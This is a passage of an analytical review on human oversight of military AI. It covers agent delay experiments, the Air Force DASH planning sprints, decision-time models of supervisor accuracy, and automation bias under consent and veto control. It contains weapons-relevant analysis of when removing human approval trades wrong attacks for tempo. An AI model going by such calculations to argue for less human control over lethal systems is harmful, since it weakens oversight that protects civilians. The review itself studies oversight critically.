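For delays between 0.1 and 8.6 seconds, the team lost about 247 points for each second the agent waited. People also reported a heavier workload as the delay grew towards 5.6 seconds. But when the agent was fast, people no longer made the first decision about anything. A few volunteers disliked the agent and raced it, drawing about half the routes themselves when the delay was 2.6 seconds, but their two best scores also came at the two shortest delays.

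The simulation predicted who would draw the routes well, accounting for about 99% of the variation in the averages across the five delays. It predicted scores less well, accounting for 78% of the variation, and its predictions were too optimistic at every delay. It is encouraging for users of combat models that a simple rule about human reliance, fitted to one experiment and extended by a guess, could forecast how a different group of people would divide the work. However, such models may be less reliable for predicting how well the team will do.

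These findings may carry over to weapons only in part. Goodman and colleagues mention air defence as a similar environment, since the operator there can't control how fast events arrive. The fastest agent also resembles a weapon under veto control that fires before its supervisor can react. In the game, however, people could still correct a bad route, because the ship flew on for some time after the agent had drawn it. Most of their supervision consisted of steering the ship around obstacles during that time, and such corrections are often impossible after a missile launch.

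The agent's mistakes were also frequent, predictable and easy to see, such as a straight line running through a no-fly zone. Goodman and colleagues warn that a very fast agent might leave people too inattentive to notice its errors, particularly if ships arrived more slowly and people had little to do. Neither experiment tested this, because ships arrived every two seconds throughout and neither experiment included rare, well-hidden errors to see who would catch them. Measuring human involvement by who draws the line can therefore point to possible problems with oversight, but it does not measure oversight itself.

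### Faster plans and the people who must check them

Space Navigator's agent acts on its own, but the US Air Force has since tested software that proposes plans and leaves the decision to people, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and an Air Force team get two weeks to write the software, which then competes with military staff on simulated problems. The Air Force said that in the first sprint, in 2025, the software made planning seven times as fast, with no more mistakes than people made.

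The second sprint was about matching weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate. Some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked, and the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

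Henley's article for an Air Force public affairs office, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable and describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". One tool produced valid recommendations 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Claude and Henley may both be right if the human teams made about as many mistakes as the software.

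By the third sprint, in September 2025, the best tool seemed to have overtaken people on quality too. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the staff under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but some of the problems involved ships or electronic signals, and everyone had about 20 pages of new material to absorb, so the 48% is for people working outside their training. The 97% is for the best tool only, and the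 company behind it had put all the data into a form its software could read. Writing the plans is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing an executable plan.

Weather is another reason to doubt the 97% score, given what had gone wrong in the second sprint. Henley notes that the simulation could not fully model weather, so the organisers added closed airfields and delays by hand. The score is therefore poor evidence that the software had learned to avoid using infrared weapons in cloud.

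The number of plans may matter as much for human supervision as their quality. In the second sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are invalid, and even at 97%, 180 are invalid. At 30 seconds per solution, a person would need 50 hours to check all 6,000. Checking only the top three for each problem would take half an hour, but the person would then see only the solutions the software ranked highest. None of these reports includes how long people took to check a plan or how many invalid plans they caught. Anyone relying on human checks as the safeguard would want both figures first.

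In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, which U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes as combining software from the first three sprints. 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites an Air Force captain as saying that the team could now do five or six tasks in an hour instead of one. This is a participant's impression and does not address accuracy, but it is a more believable guide to operational tempo than the 400-fold figure. When software makes one step almost instant, the other steps limit the overall speed, as the share-of-cycle calculation suggests.

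*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later sprint in which researchers collected data on the operators' workload. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the series for the Air Force's research laboratory, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's mental resources. Whether this helps oversight depends on whether commanders use the spare capacity to have operators examine each plan more closely or to send them more plans.

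### Delegated authority and the legality of a strike

A tactically valid plan can still be unlawful. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated a person and an AI system making this proportionality assessment together. They used a system-dynamics model, in which equations determine how a few quantities for the whole team rise and fall, rather than an agent-based model.

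The model follows six quantities: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation (S), the person's trust in the AI (T), the authority delegated to the AI (U) and the person's mental workload (C). Authority changes at the rate

dU/dt = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

where σ is the uncertainty of the environment. Trust and shared awareness push authority up, and uncertainty pulls it down. In the example, planners have an hour to assess a cyberattack that would disable an air-defence network in a coastal city but might also cut off hospitals and shipping control. The starting values are T = 0.40, S = 0.25 and σ = 0.35, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, so authority at first grows at 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18 per unit of time.

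For about half an hour, the person and the AI learn from each other and the proportionality score stays slightly above zero. Then trust collapses, followed by authority, and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44% of the hour. Maathuis and Cools treat this as a legal failure that requires the planners to delay, abandon or replan the strike.

That failure comes from how they defined military advantage. In their model, it depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so when people take authority back, the strike becomes less valuable and therefore less proportionate. Outside the model, a person taking over the assessment doesn't reduce the value of disabling an air-defence network. A slower assessment might miss the moment to attack, but the model would have to include the time lost to capture this, and it doesn't.

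The workload equation has a problem as well. It reads

dC/dt = θ₁TR − θ₂(1 − U)

where TR is the rate at which tasks arrive and 1 − U is the share of work that the person still does by hand. Maathuis and Cools describe the second term as the relief that autonomy brings. As printed, though, the relief is greatest when the person does everything (U = 0) and disappears when the AI does everything (U = 1). The 44% is best read as an illustration of how such a model behaves, with no bearing on how often a real assessment would fail.

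Maathuis and Cools model accountability as an influence on the team, through a feedback loop in which more delegated authority leads to more human review. They do not score whether anyone could explain the decision afterwards.

### How perfect target recognition can decide the result

Suppose a modeller wants to know whether to remove a ten-second human approval from a 15-second engagement cycle. The weapon can complete 40 engagements in ten minutes with approval and 120 without it. If the simulation assumes that the software always recognises its targets correctly, approval reduces the number of successful engagements by 80 and prevents no mistakes. More runs would not reveal a reason to keep the human, because the assumption rules out the errors that the human was there to catch.

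Now let 5% of the machine's recommendations be wrong, and let the supervisor catch 80% of those while never refusing a correct one.

| In ten minutes | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 40 | 120 |
| Right attacks | 38 | 114 |
| Wrong recommendations | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 0.4 | 6 |

Removing approval now gains 76 right attacks and adds 5.6 wrong ones, or about one wrong attack for every 14 right ones gained. Whether that is acceptable depends on the targets. A commander might accept this ratio at once when the targets are incoming missiles over empty sea, but it would be very hard to justify when they are vehicles on a road used by civilians.

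Most of the reduction in wrong attacks comes from the slower pace, which cuts wrong recommendations from six to two before the supervisor judges any of them. The supervisor's judgement prevents another 1.6 wrong attacks. A study that compared only the totals would attribute all 5.6 prevented attacks to judgement, although a timer that made the weapon wait ten seconds would have prevented four of them.

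Assuming a perfect human is just as misleading, because a modeller who then cuts approval time from ten seconds to two will find that the supervisor still catches every error. A real supervisor's catch rate probably depends on the time allowed and on whether they fall into automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without enough checking.

Several of the studies contain assumptions that rule out attacks on the wrong target. Dougherty and colleagues assumed that operators marked targets with 100% accuracy on the picture they received, and named operator error as something to add later. In their simulation, a bomb can miss its target but can't hit the wrong vehicle. Thirtyacre's pilots knew that the other aircraft was an enemy. These assumptions were reasonable for studies of signal delay, but they mean that neither study provides evidence against human approval as a protection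 from mistaken attacks. Calfee and Rowe allowed mistaken identity but did not let the team fire.

None of the studies here uses an agent-based model that both varies approval time and scores accountability, so any account of the trade-off must combine separate results.

| Study | Did it vary human time? | Tempo | Wrong attacks | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESU | People could interrupt, but there are no published figures | Described as slower, without figures | No figures | No |
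| Thirtyacre | No, it varied control delay | No, it measured position in the fight | No | No |
| Dougherty and colleagues | No, it varied signal delay | No | Only the distance from the right target | No |
| Calfee and Rowe | The model includes decision times, but there are no figures for their effect | Time per task | Classification errors, with no firing | Detailed logs, but no test of them |
| Goodman | No, it varied the machine's delay | Team score | No, only corrected routes | No, only the human share of the work |
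| DASH | No, it compared people with software | Speed and number of plans | Invalid plans, with no attacks | No |
| Maathuis and Cools | No | No | A proportionality score | Review affects the team, but has no score |

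## How human judgement changes with the seconds available

The worked example of removing approval assumed that a supervisor catches 80% of wrong recommendations. The real figure depends partly on how many seconds the supervisor has. Most of the evidence comes from drivers, police officers, soldiers in simulators and volunteers playing shooting games, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to supervisors at a weapon console.

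Within the decision window, a supervisor has to notice the recommendation, perceive what the display shows, understand what it means, predict what will happen next, choose, and act. The psychologist Mica Endsley calls perceiving, understanding and predicting "situation awareness". In the case of the helicopter labelled as a rocket, the operator has to see its speed and height, realise that they don't suit a rocket, and work out where it is going before choosing to refuse the recommendation.

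### Why reaction time is a poor guide

*Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of gaze training for police cadets, cites an experiment on how fast officers can return fire. Suspects took 360 milliseconds on average to raise a gun and shoot. Officers who were already aiming at the suspect took 380 milliseconds to fire after he first moved. That time covers little more than noticing a movement and pulling a trigger, since the officers already knew whom to watch.

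Research on automated cars shows how much longer the other steps take. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) reviews simulator studies in which a warning tells a distracted driver to take back control. In one, drivers looked up after about half a second, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about three seconds. Other studies suggest that steering may take 20 to 40 seconds to become fully steady again.

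A supervisor can respond much faster than they can judge a target. If an approval is logged after 1.5 seconds, investigators can conclude only that the operator was awake and at the console.

### A model of deciding by a deadline

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two alternatives, such as rocket or helicopter, as a running total of noisy evidence. Each moment adds a small step to the total. On average the steps lead towards the truth, but any single step may lead away from it. In symbols, the total x changes by

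dx = μ dt + σ dW

where μ is the average rate at which evidence builds up, σ is the strength of the noise and W is a random walk. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, apply the model to an operator who looks for anomalies in what a drone has recorded and has to answer by a deadline T.

At the deadline, the person picks whichever alternative the total favours. The total then has a normal distribution with mean μT and standard deviation σ√T. For a person who began with no leaning either way, the chance of being right is

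accuracy = Φ(μ√T/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Evidence grows in proportion to time and noise only to its square root, which is why waiting helps. It is also why waiting helps less and less.

The table shows the results for μ/σ = 0.5 per root second, a value chosen only for illustration. The last column is for a supervisor who expects 95% of the objects on the screen to be hostile.

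| Time to weigh evidence | Accuracy with no leaning | Harmless objects recognised by a supervisor who expects 95% to be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 69% | Under 1% |
| 4 s | 84% | 32% |
| 9 s | 93% | 70% |
| 16 s | 98% | 90% |

In the model, an expectation gives one alternative a head start of σ² ln(π/(1 − π))/2μ, where π is the probability that the person assigns to it in advance. If a supervisor expects a hostile object with π = 0.95, the head start equals almost six seconds of average evidence. With only one second to decide, the supervisor will nearly always call the object hostile, whether or not it is.

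Cutting the window from sixteen seconds to one would lower the supervisor's overall accuracy only from about 99% to about 95%, because calling everything hostile is right 95% of the time. But the supervisor would lose almost all ability to recognise a helicopter. The calculation gives equal weight to shooting down a helicopter and missing a rocket. A supervisor who considered the first much worse would demand more evidence before firing, and would recognise more helicopters but let more rockets through.

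T includes only the time available for weighing evidence. If noticing the alert and pressing the button together take two seconds, a ten-second window leaves eight seconds, and the supervisor with no leaning is right 92% of the time. A five-second window leaves three seconds, and accuracy falls to 81%.

Psychologists have applied the model to a laboratory shooting task, in which participants see a person holding an object and press "shoot" for a gun or "don't shoot" for something harmless. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* summarises earlier experiments that varied the deadline. When participants had 630 milliseconds to respond, racial bias appeared mainly in their errors, and they were more likely to shoot unarmed Black targets than unarmed White ones. When they had 850 milliseconds, the bias tended to appear in response times instead, and they were slower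 to choose "don't shoot" for unarmed Black targets. The extra fifth of a second seems to have let people correct an initial leaning towards shooting, though it still slowed their responses.

People make these decisions very quickly. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* reanalyses one such experiment, in which participants overran the 850-millisecond limit in only 3% of trials. Applying the same equation to a sixteen-second judgement about an aircraft is an extrapolation, so the general shape of the curve is more believable than any particular percentage.

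### What drivers take in between one second and twenty

Lu and colleagues also measured how awareness builds up over longer periods. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, as seen by a driver with four or six other cars nearby. Each person watched 24 clips, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the cars on a map of the road and marked whether each was moving slower than, faster than or at the same speed as their own. Two groups saw clips with the same ending but different lengths, so the researchers could compare viewing times for the same traffic.

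| What participants had to reproduce | When more time stopped making a clear difference |
|---|---|
| Position across the road | After about 3 s |
| The number of cars | After about 7 s |
| Overall positions | After about 12 s |
| Relative speeds | Still improving at 20 s |

Speed came last because people have to work it out from changes in the scene, and they can't follow a car until they have found it. The eye-tracking data fitted this explanation. Participants at first looked about equally at the road and the mirrors, then looked more at the road and less often at the mirrors.

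Participants were poor judges of whether they had enough time. They felt less rushed with longer clips, but those who felt most rushed did not reliably make more mistakes than the others. So after a mistaken attack, an operator's sincere statement that there was enough time to assess the target would be weak evidence that there was.

The task Lu and colleagues studied resembles air defence in one important way, because an operator watching several aircraft also has to find each one before judging where it is heading. Their timings are less applicable, and could be too long or too short. Twenty seconds may be too long an estimate for a weapon supervisor, because a radar display shows an object's speed, which the participants had to infer. The other cars' speeds also differed from the participant's own by at most 2.5 metres per second, a much finer distinction than the one between a rocket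 and a helicopter.

On the other hand, the participants were young people at an engineering university who watched closely because they knew what the question would be. The cars never braked or changed lanes, and nobody had to decide anything. Lu and colleagues think their figures may underestimate the time a real driver needs. The experiment also left out the hardest part of judging a target, which is working out what an object is and what the person inside it intends.

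*Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* does not recommend a general warning time for drivers, because the time needed depends so much on how complicated the traffic is. The same caution applies to any single figure for weapons, including the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed. A combat modeller could still use the shape of the results. The paper presents a numerical model that predicts awareness from the time elapsed, and a curve like that would represent a human supervisor better than a fixed error rate.

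### Returning to the screen after a long wait

Lu's participants were already looking at the road when each clip began. A supervisor of an air-defence gun may have been watching an empty sky for hours, and so would use some of the available seconds to refocus on the task.

In the simulator experiment in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, an automated car handed control back to the driver 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard, while a comparison group drove manually throughout. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as the manual drivers. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate from earlier research that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness. In another study that Lu reviews, few drivers with two seconds'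 warning got through a dangerous situation safely, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better.

A weapon supervisor may face a hidden hazard like the one in the driving simulator. An alert draws the supervisor's eyes to the object the software has picked out, but not to a friendly aircraft flying behind it. The supervisor has to look for that aircraft, as the drivers had to look for a pedestrian who might step out. However, the drivers had been out of the task for the length of a simulator run, and a supervisor who has been on watch for a whole shift could take longer to return to it.

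### Missed threats and wrong attacks

A supervisor can fail by letting a threat through or by attacking a friend or a civilian. A study that counts only missed threats can make a hasty decision-maker look excellent. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 people faced three role players in a close-combat exercise. All 24 fired on the armed attacker, but six also fired on an unarmed person who behaved aggressively, and two fired on an unarmed person who was passive.

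Soldiers often fire on unarmed people when targets appear briefly. *Examining cognition in action* (Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues, 2025) tested 356 active-duty US Army soldiers, most of them infantry, with a realistic imitation rifle and life-size projected pictures. Each picture appeared for one second. Twenty-five showed someone pointing a weapon at the soldier, and five showed someone with no weapon. On average, soldiers fired on 29% of the unarmed people in the first round of the study and 22% in the second.

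Every picture had the same one-second limit, so the study can't separate the effect of time from that of anything else. The mix of pictures probably mattered too. When five out of six people are armed, a soldier learns to expect a gun, and in the drift-diffusion model a strong expectation distorts decisions most when time is short. The experiment is better evidence about attention. Soldiers who did well at a dull computer task, pressing a key for every digit except 3, also shot fewer unarmed people. The correlation was 0.18, so the task accounted for only about 3% of the differences between soldiers, too little for a commander to use it to pick reliable supervisors.

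Wrong attacks also happen in scenes that last longer than a second. In the realistic shooting simulations of *Heart rate of fire*, participants shot a non-hostile person in 26 of 125 runs where there was nobody they should have shot. They did so in 4 of 68 runs where a person's hostility changed during the encounter. Perhaps participants watched more carefully when behaviour could change, but the scenarios also differed in other ways, and four is a very small number of cases.

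In the most recent military experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets identified a target and could then reconsider after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The experiment is mainly evidence about reliance on advice, including wrong advice from a machine, rather than about decision time.

### Decision aids and information that arrives late

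Designers can also help a hurried supervisor by supplying better information. Bryant and Smith (2011) tested two ways of doing this in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, a study for Canada's defence research agency. Their 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies, whom they could recognise by weapon, uniform, way of walking and whether the rifle was raised.

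Each volunteer did the task under three conditions: without help, with a light on the rifle that turned blue when they queried a friendly soldier, and with a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as dots. Both aids raised the share of enemies shot and lowered the share of friendly soldiers shot, and they worked about equally well.

In a second experiment, the map was ten seconds out of date. Another group of volunteers still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends. Warning them about the delay made no difference. They probably shot more friends because a friend who had walked for ten seconds was no longer where the dot was, so the map seemed to show that the figure in the rifle sight was not a friend. Enemies never appeared on the map, so the delay gave the volunteers no reason to spare them.

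Bryant and Smith attribute the extra mistakes to a greater readiness to shoot, because participants' measured ability to tell friend from enemy did not fall significantly. With 23 usable participants, they could have missed a moderate fall. They varied the age of the information, not the time allowed for the decision, so the result applies most directly to a supervisor with a slow data link. Such a supervisor could have plenty of time to decide and still attack the wrong target because the information was out of date.

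Bryant and Smith told their volunteers that enemies who got past would attack an orphanage, because volunteers in earlier trials had been so afraid of shooting friends that they held back too much. The balance between shooting friends and letting enemies past therefore depended partly on the briefing. Bryant and Smith also abandoned their analysis of response times because they could not tell when a volunteer had first noticed a figure. A weapon's log has the same weakness if it records when an alert appeared but not when the operator saw it.

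A simpler rule can save time as well. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, asked 186 people, nearly all without military experience, to classify vehicles approaching a simulated checkpoint as civilian or hostile. A vehicle took about 28 seconds to arrive if it slowed down and 17 if it didn't. Each participant learned one of three aids, which all led to the same answer for any given vehicle: a short decision tree that stops as soon as the answer is settled, a full tree that always goes through all three questions, or a table of risks. Those with the short tree misapplied it in 10% of cases on average, compared with about 13% for the other two groups. The short-tree group also remembered its aid better in a surprise test.

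These errors were failures to follow the rule, and the experiment did not test whether the rule was right about real drivers. This difference matters at real checkpoints. Keller and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 reports from Afghanistan, in which soldiers had injured or killed 204 civilians without averting a single suicide attack by vehicle.

### Stress, fatigue and experience

Stress can make people act sooner without making them worse at telling friend from enemy. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel made shoot/don't-shoot decisions with and without the threat of an electric shock. Under threat they responded earlier and felt less confident, but they distinguished friends from enemies about as well as without it. Unclear images harmed their decisions more than the threat did, making them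 more likely to shoot enemies and friends alike.

Pressure may also affect a soldier's aim more than the decision to fire. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which pressure lowered shooting accuracy by 14.8% but raised the likelihood of decision errors only slightly. A supervisor at a console doesn't have to aim, so the effect on decisions is the relevant one. However, none of the people in these studies was in a real battle, and the threat of a shock is less stressful than incoming fire.

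The evidence on fatigue is thinner. Andrews, of the US Air Force's research laboratory, lists sleep loss and continuous operations among the main factors in past friendly-fire deaths, along with stress, poor situation awareness and the tendency to see what one expects. But a history of accidents can't show how much each factor contributed. Fatigue had a large effect on errors in Calfee and Rowe's air-defence model, but that effect was based on expert opinion. Neither source measured how many more seconds a tired operator needs.

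Experience helps people look in the right place. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that elite officers increased the share of their gaze on the object in a suspect's hand from 18% to 71% before correctly shooting an armed suspect. Frequent drivers in Lu's experiment also judged distances and speeds better. A supervisor who knows which detail the decision depends on needs less time to find it.

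Experience does not always bring restraint. In *A Reasonable Officer*, 28% of police officers made at least one lethal-force error in a realistic scenario. Some shot a person with a knife who was threatening only self-harm. Others shot a bystander who quickly pulled out a phone to film. The odds of shooting the person with the knife rose by 12% with each additional year of service and by 37% with each higher level of training. Only 14 officers made that error, so these estimates are rough, but they do not support the idea that veterans can safely be given less time to decide.

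### When more time stops helping

In some tasks, such as matching two photographs of faces, all the evidence is available at once. Experiments cited in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found about 60% accuracy when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% with two seconds or no limit. Other experiments found that people did worse with two seconds than with eight, ten or thirty. People take five or six seconds when they have no time limit. Extra time stops helping once they have compared everything in the pictures, which takes longer with difficult pairs.

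Time limits also reduce detection more when cancers are hard to see on an X-ray. In an experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, radiologists found 70% of obvious cancers when they had a quarter of a second and 98% when they had unlimited time. For subtle cancers, the figures were 30% and 74%. If a commander sets the decision window by timing operators on easy targets, the window will be too short for doubtful targets, where a human check is most useful.

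At Keller's checkpoint, participants usually couldn't count the people in a vehicle until it was close, so the later seconds were much more useful than the early ones. Waiting can also be worthwhile with a radar track, because the aircraft may reveal more by turning, slowing down or answering a radio call.

More time helps little when the display contains no independent evidence. If the console shows only the word "rocket" and a confidence score, the operator will know no more after a minute than after two seconds. The drift-diffusion formula does not account for this because it assumes that noise is independent from moment to moment and therefore averages out over time. Looking longer does not remove a constant error, such as that of a radar that consistently misreads height.

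One can add such an error to the formula by letting the rate of evidence itself be wrong by a fixed amount with standard deviation τ. For a supervisor with no leaning, accuracy becomes

Φ(μ/√(σ²/T + τ²))

As T grows, this approaches a ceiling of Φ(μ/τ). If τ = μ and the other values stay as before, the ceiling is 84%, and accuracy is 67% after one second, 76% after four, 80% after nine and 81% after sixteen. In this illustration, a supervisor with a flawed sensor and unlimited time is no more accurate than one with a sound sensor and four seconds. A second source with different weaknesses, such as a camera or a list of friendly flights, could raise the ceiling if the supervisor has time to consult it.

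Srivastava and colleagues weigh accuracy against delay by giving each correct decision a value and subtracting a penalty for every second the operator takes. With the illustrative numbers, no leaning and no sensor error, another second of evidence adds about three percentage points of accuracy after four seconds, but only one after nine. If the penalty per second is 1% of the value of a correct decision, the operator should decide after about nine seconds. A commander who cares mostly about rare harmless objects should allow longer, because the supervisor who expects 95% of objects to be hostile recognises 70% of the harmless ones after nine seconds and 90% after sixteen.

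Some decisions to attack have no agreed right answer, so accuracy can't measure what time adds to them. For *Split-Second Decisions*, a study of time pressure, AI assistance and responsibility, five military officers rated 128 situations with different military stakes and risks to civilians, and found 55 morally demanding. Five other officers then considered each of the 55 and chose to attack 20% of the time. The researchers kept 15 situations in which at least one officer would have attacked. In situations like these, a supervisor could know every fact on the first screen and still need time to weigh them, and an investigator could later ask for the supervisor's reasons.

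## Why supervisors accept machine recommendations under time pressure

Nobody gave the drivers and most of the shooters in the experiments on decision time a machine's opinion. A weapon supervisor usually starts with the machine's answer already on the screen, and may simply accept it. Automation bias covers two kinds of error:

- **Acting on wrong advice (commission).** The software labels a friendly helicopter as a rocket, and the operator authorises fire.
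- **Missing what the machine does not flag (omission).** The software overlooks a real rocket, and the operator, who could have spotted it on the radar picture, waits for an alarm.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A remedy for one mistake can worsen the other, because an operator trained to doubt the machine will also doubt it when it is right.

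### When accepting the advice is sensible

How often a supervisor agrees with the machine does not show how well they judge its recommendations. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A supervisor who refuses exactly those 50 agrees with the software 95% of the time, but so does one who refuses 50 at random and catches, on average, only two or three of the wrong ones. To tell them apart, an investigator needs cases where the correct answer is known, and must count the wrong recommendations each supervisor accepted and the right ones each refused.

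Following a reliable aid may also be the best a hurried person can do. In the earlier drift-diffusion illustration, a supervisor with no leaning was right 84% of the time after four seconds. If the aid is right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the supervisor's, the probability that only the aid is right is 0.95 × 0.16, or about 0.15. The probability that only the supervisor is right is 0.84 × 0.05, or about 0.04. When they disagree, the aid is therefore right nearly four times out of five.

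| Time to weigh evidence | Supervisor's accuracy alone | How often the aid is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 69% | About 90% |
| 4 s | 84% | About 80% |
| 9 s | 93% | About 60% |
| 16 s | 98% | About 30% |

On these numbers, a supervisor with less time should defer to the aid more, though the stakes can still justify a refusal. With four seconds to decide, the aid is between three and four times as likely to be right as the supervisor. A supervisor who thinks shooting down a helicopter is ten times as bad as missing a rocket should therefore hold fire when the aid reports a rocket but they think they see a helicopter. Reliance on the aid becomes bias when it exceeds what the aid's reliability and the stakes justify.

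Reliable aids can encourage automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more reliable aid may still produce fewer wrong attacks. If an aid is wrong 10% of the time and its supervisor catches half of the errors, 5% of recommendations lead to mistakes. With an aid that is wrong 1% of the time, only 1% do, even if the supervisor catches none. But an inquiry into one of those mistakes would find that the supervisor had approved every recommendation.

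### Early experiments with military decision aids

The engineer Mary Cummings studied this problem in aids for planning missile strikes. Controllers of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk can redirect a missile in flight, so when a new target appears they must quickly choose which missile to send. A trial of a rough prototype showed the potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controller's performance. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argued that decision aids are particularly vulnerable to ethical problems with automation and accountability, which interface designers do not always recognise.

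Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions and tightened the time requirements towards the end of the experiment. Participants used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. They may have used the tool to do the same work faster, so heavier use of an aid under time pressure is weak evidence that the operator stopped thinking.

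Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared automated aids that only organised information with aids that recommended a decision. Their 18 participants did a simulated command-and-control task in which they paired targets with units that could attack them. Correct automation sped up their decisions. When a usually reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised information. People who still have to compare the options themselves may be more likely to notice the error.

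Imperfect automation can also impair professionals' performance. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, tested civilian air traffic controllers, who detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. With imperfect automation, their performance fell significantly. It tended to fall further when the automation missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, but this difference was marginal. Controllers given imperfect automation also felt more confident that they could manage without it, which suggests that they had noticed its faults, but their performance still fell.

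### Approval and veto in drone experiments

A person who must approve each attack may stay more attentive than one who can only veto it, since an attack subject only to a veto goes ahead if the person does nothing. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which Ruff and colleagues compared such arrangements using simulated drones. Performance improved most when the automation needed the operator's consent before acting. Manual control did not reduce the operators' workload. Operators who only had to override the automation were less aware of the situation and could "slack off" until it was too late to intervene. The automation in these experiments was about 95% reliable.

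Rebensky and colleagues then ran their own comparison. They recruited civilians and others through email, flyers and social media, not as a military sample, and analysed the results of 41 people, more than half of whom had no experience with drones. Each person flew four five-minute missions with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along possible convoy routes. The drones missed two targets per mission and mislabelled two of those they found, so they were about 92% reliable at each job. The person's part in labelling changed from mission to mission:

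- **Manual.** The drone found a target, and the person labelled it as friendly, enemy or neutral.
- **Advice.** The drone suggested a label, but the person still had to select one.
- **Consent.** The drone selected a label, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto.** The drone labelled the target and filed it as solved, and the person could change the label afterwards.

| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | People who chose an unsafe route |
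|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

People had significantly higher accuracy, lower workload and less stress with consent or veto than with manual control or advice. Consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures. Both kinds of automation-bias error were most common in the veto condition, where people left the largest share of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected and found the smallest share of the targets the drones had missed. However, Rebensky and colleagues report no significance tests for these counts. The numbers of unsafe routes are too small to rank the conditions.

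The supervisors added little to the overall accuracy. Rebensky and colleagues count 26 targets when they explain the drones' reliability. The drones found 24 and labelled 22 correctly, so a supervisor who did nothing in the veto condition would have scored 85%. If the published percentages cover all 26 targets, the average of 88.5% means that supervisors corrected about one of the drones' four errors in each mission.

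This "veto" put less pressure on people than veto control of a weapon would, because they could correct a label at any point in the mission and no missile was in flight. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it was level 7, where the machine acts and then reports. A short deadline for stopping an attack could make people more alert or leave them too little time to respond, and this experiment can't show which. Rebensky and colleagues also didn't measure response times, so we can't tell from their results how much faster a force would act if it moved from consent to veto. They excluded six people with unusually high or low scores for trust or distrust, who may have been the most informative participants for a study of over-reliance.

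In Goodman's Space Navigator game, by contrast, the team scored best when the agent acted almost at once, but the agent's errors were easy to see and players could correct them in flight. Approval control is easier to justify when errors are hidden and a person cannot undo them.

### Random advice about whether to kill

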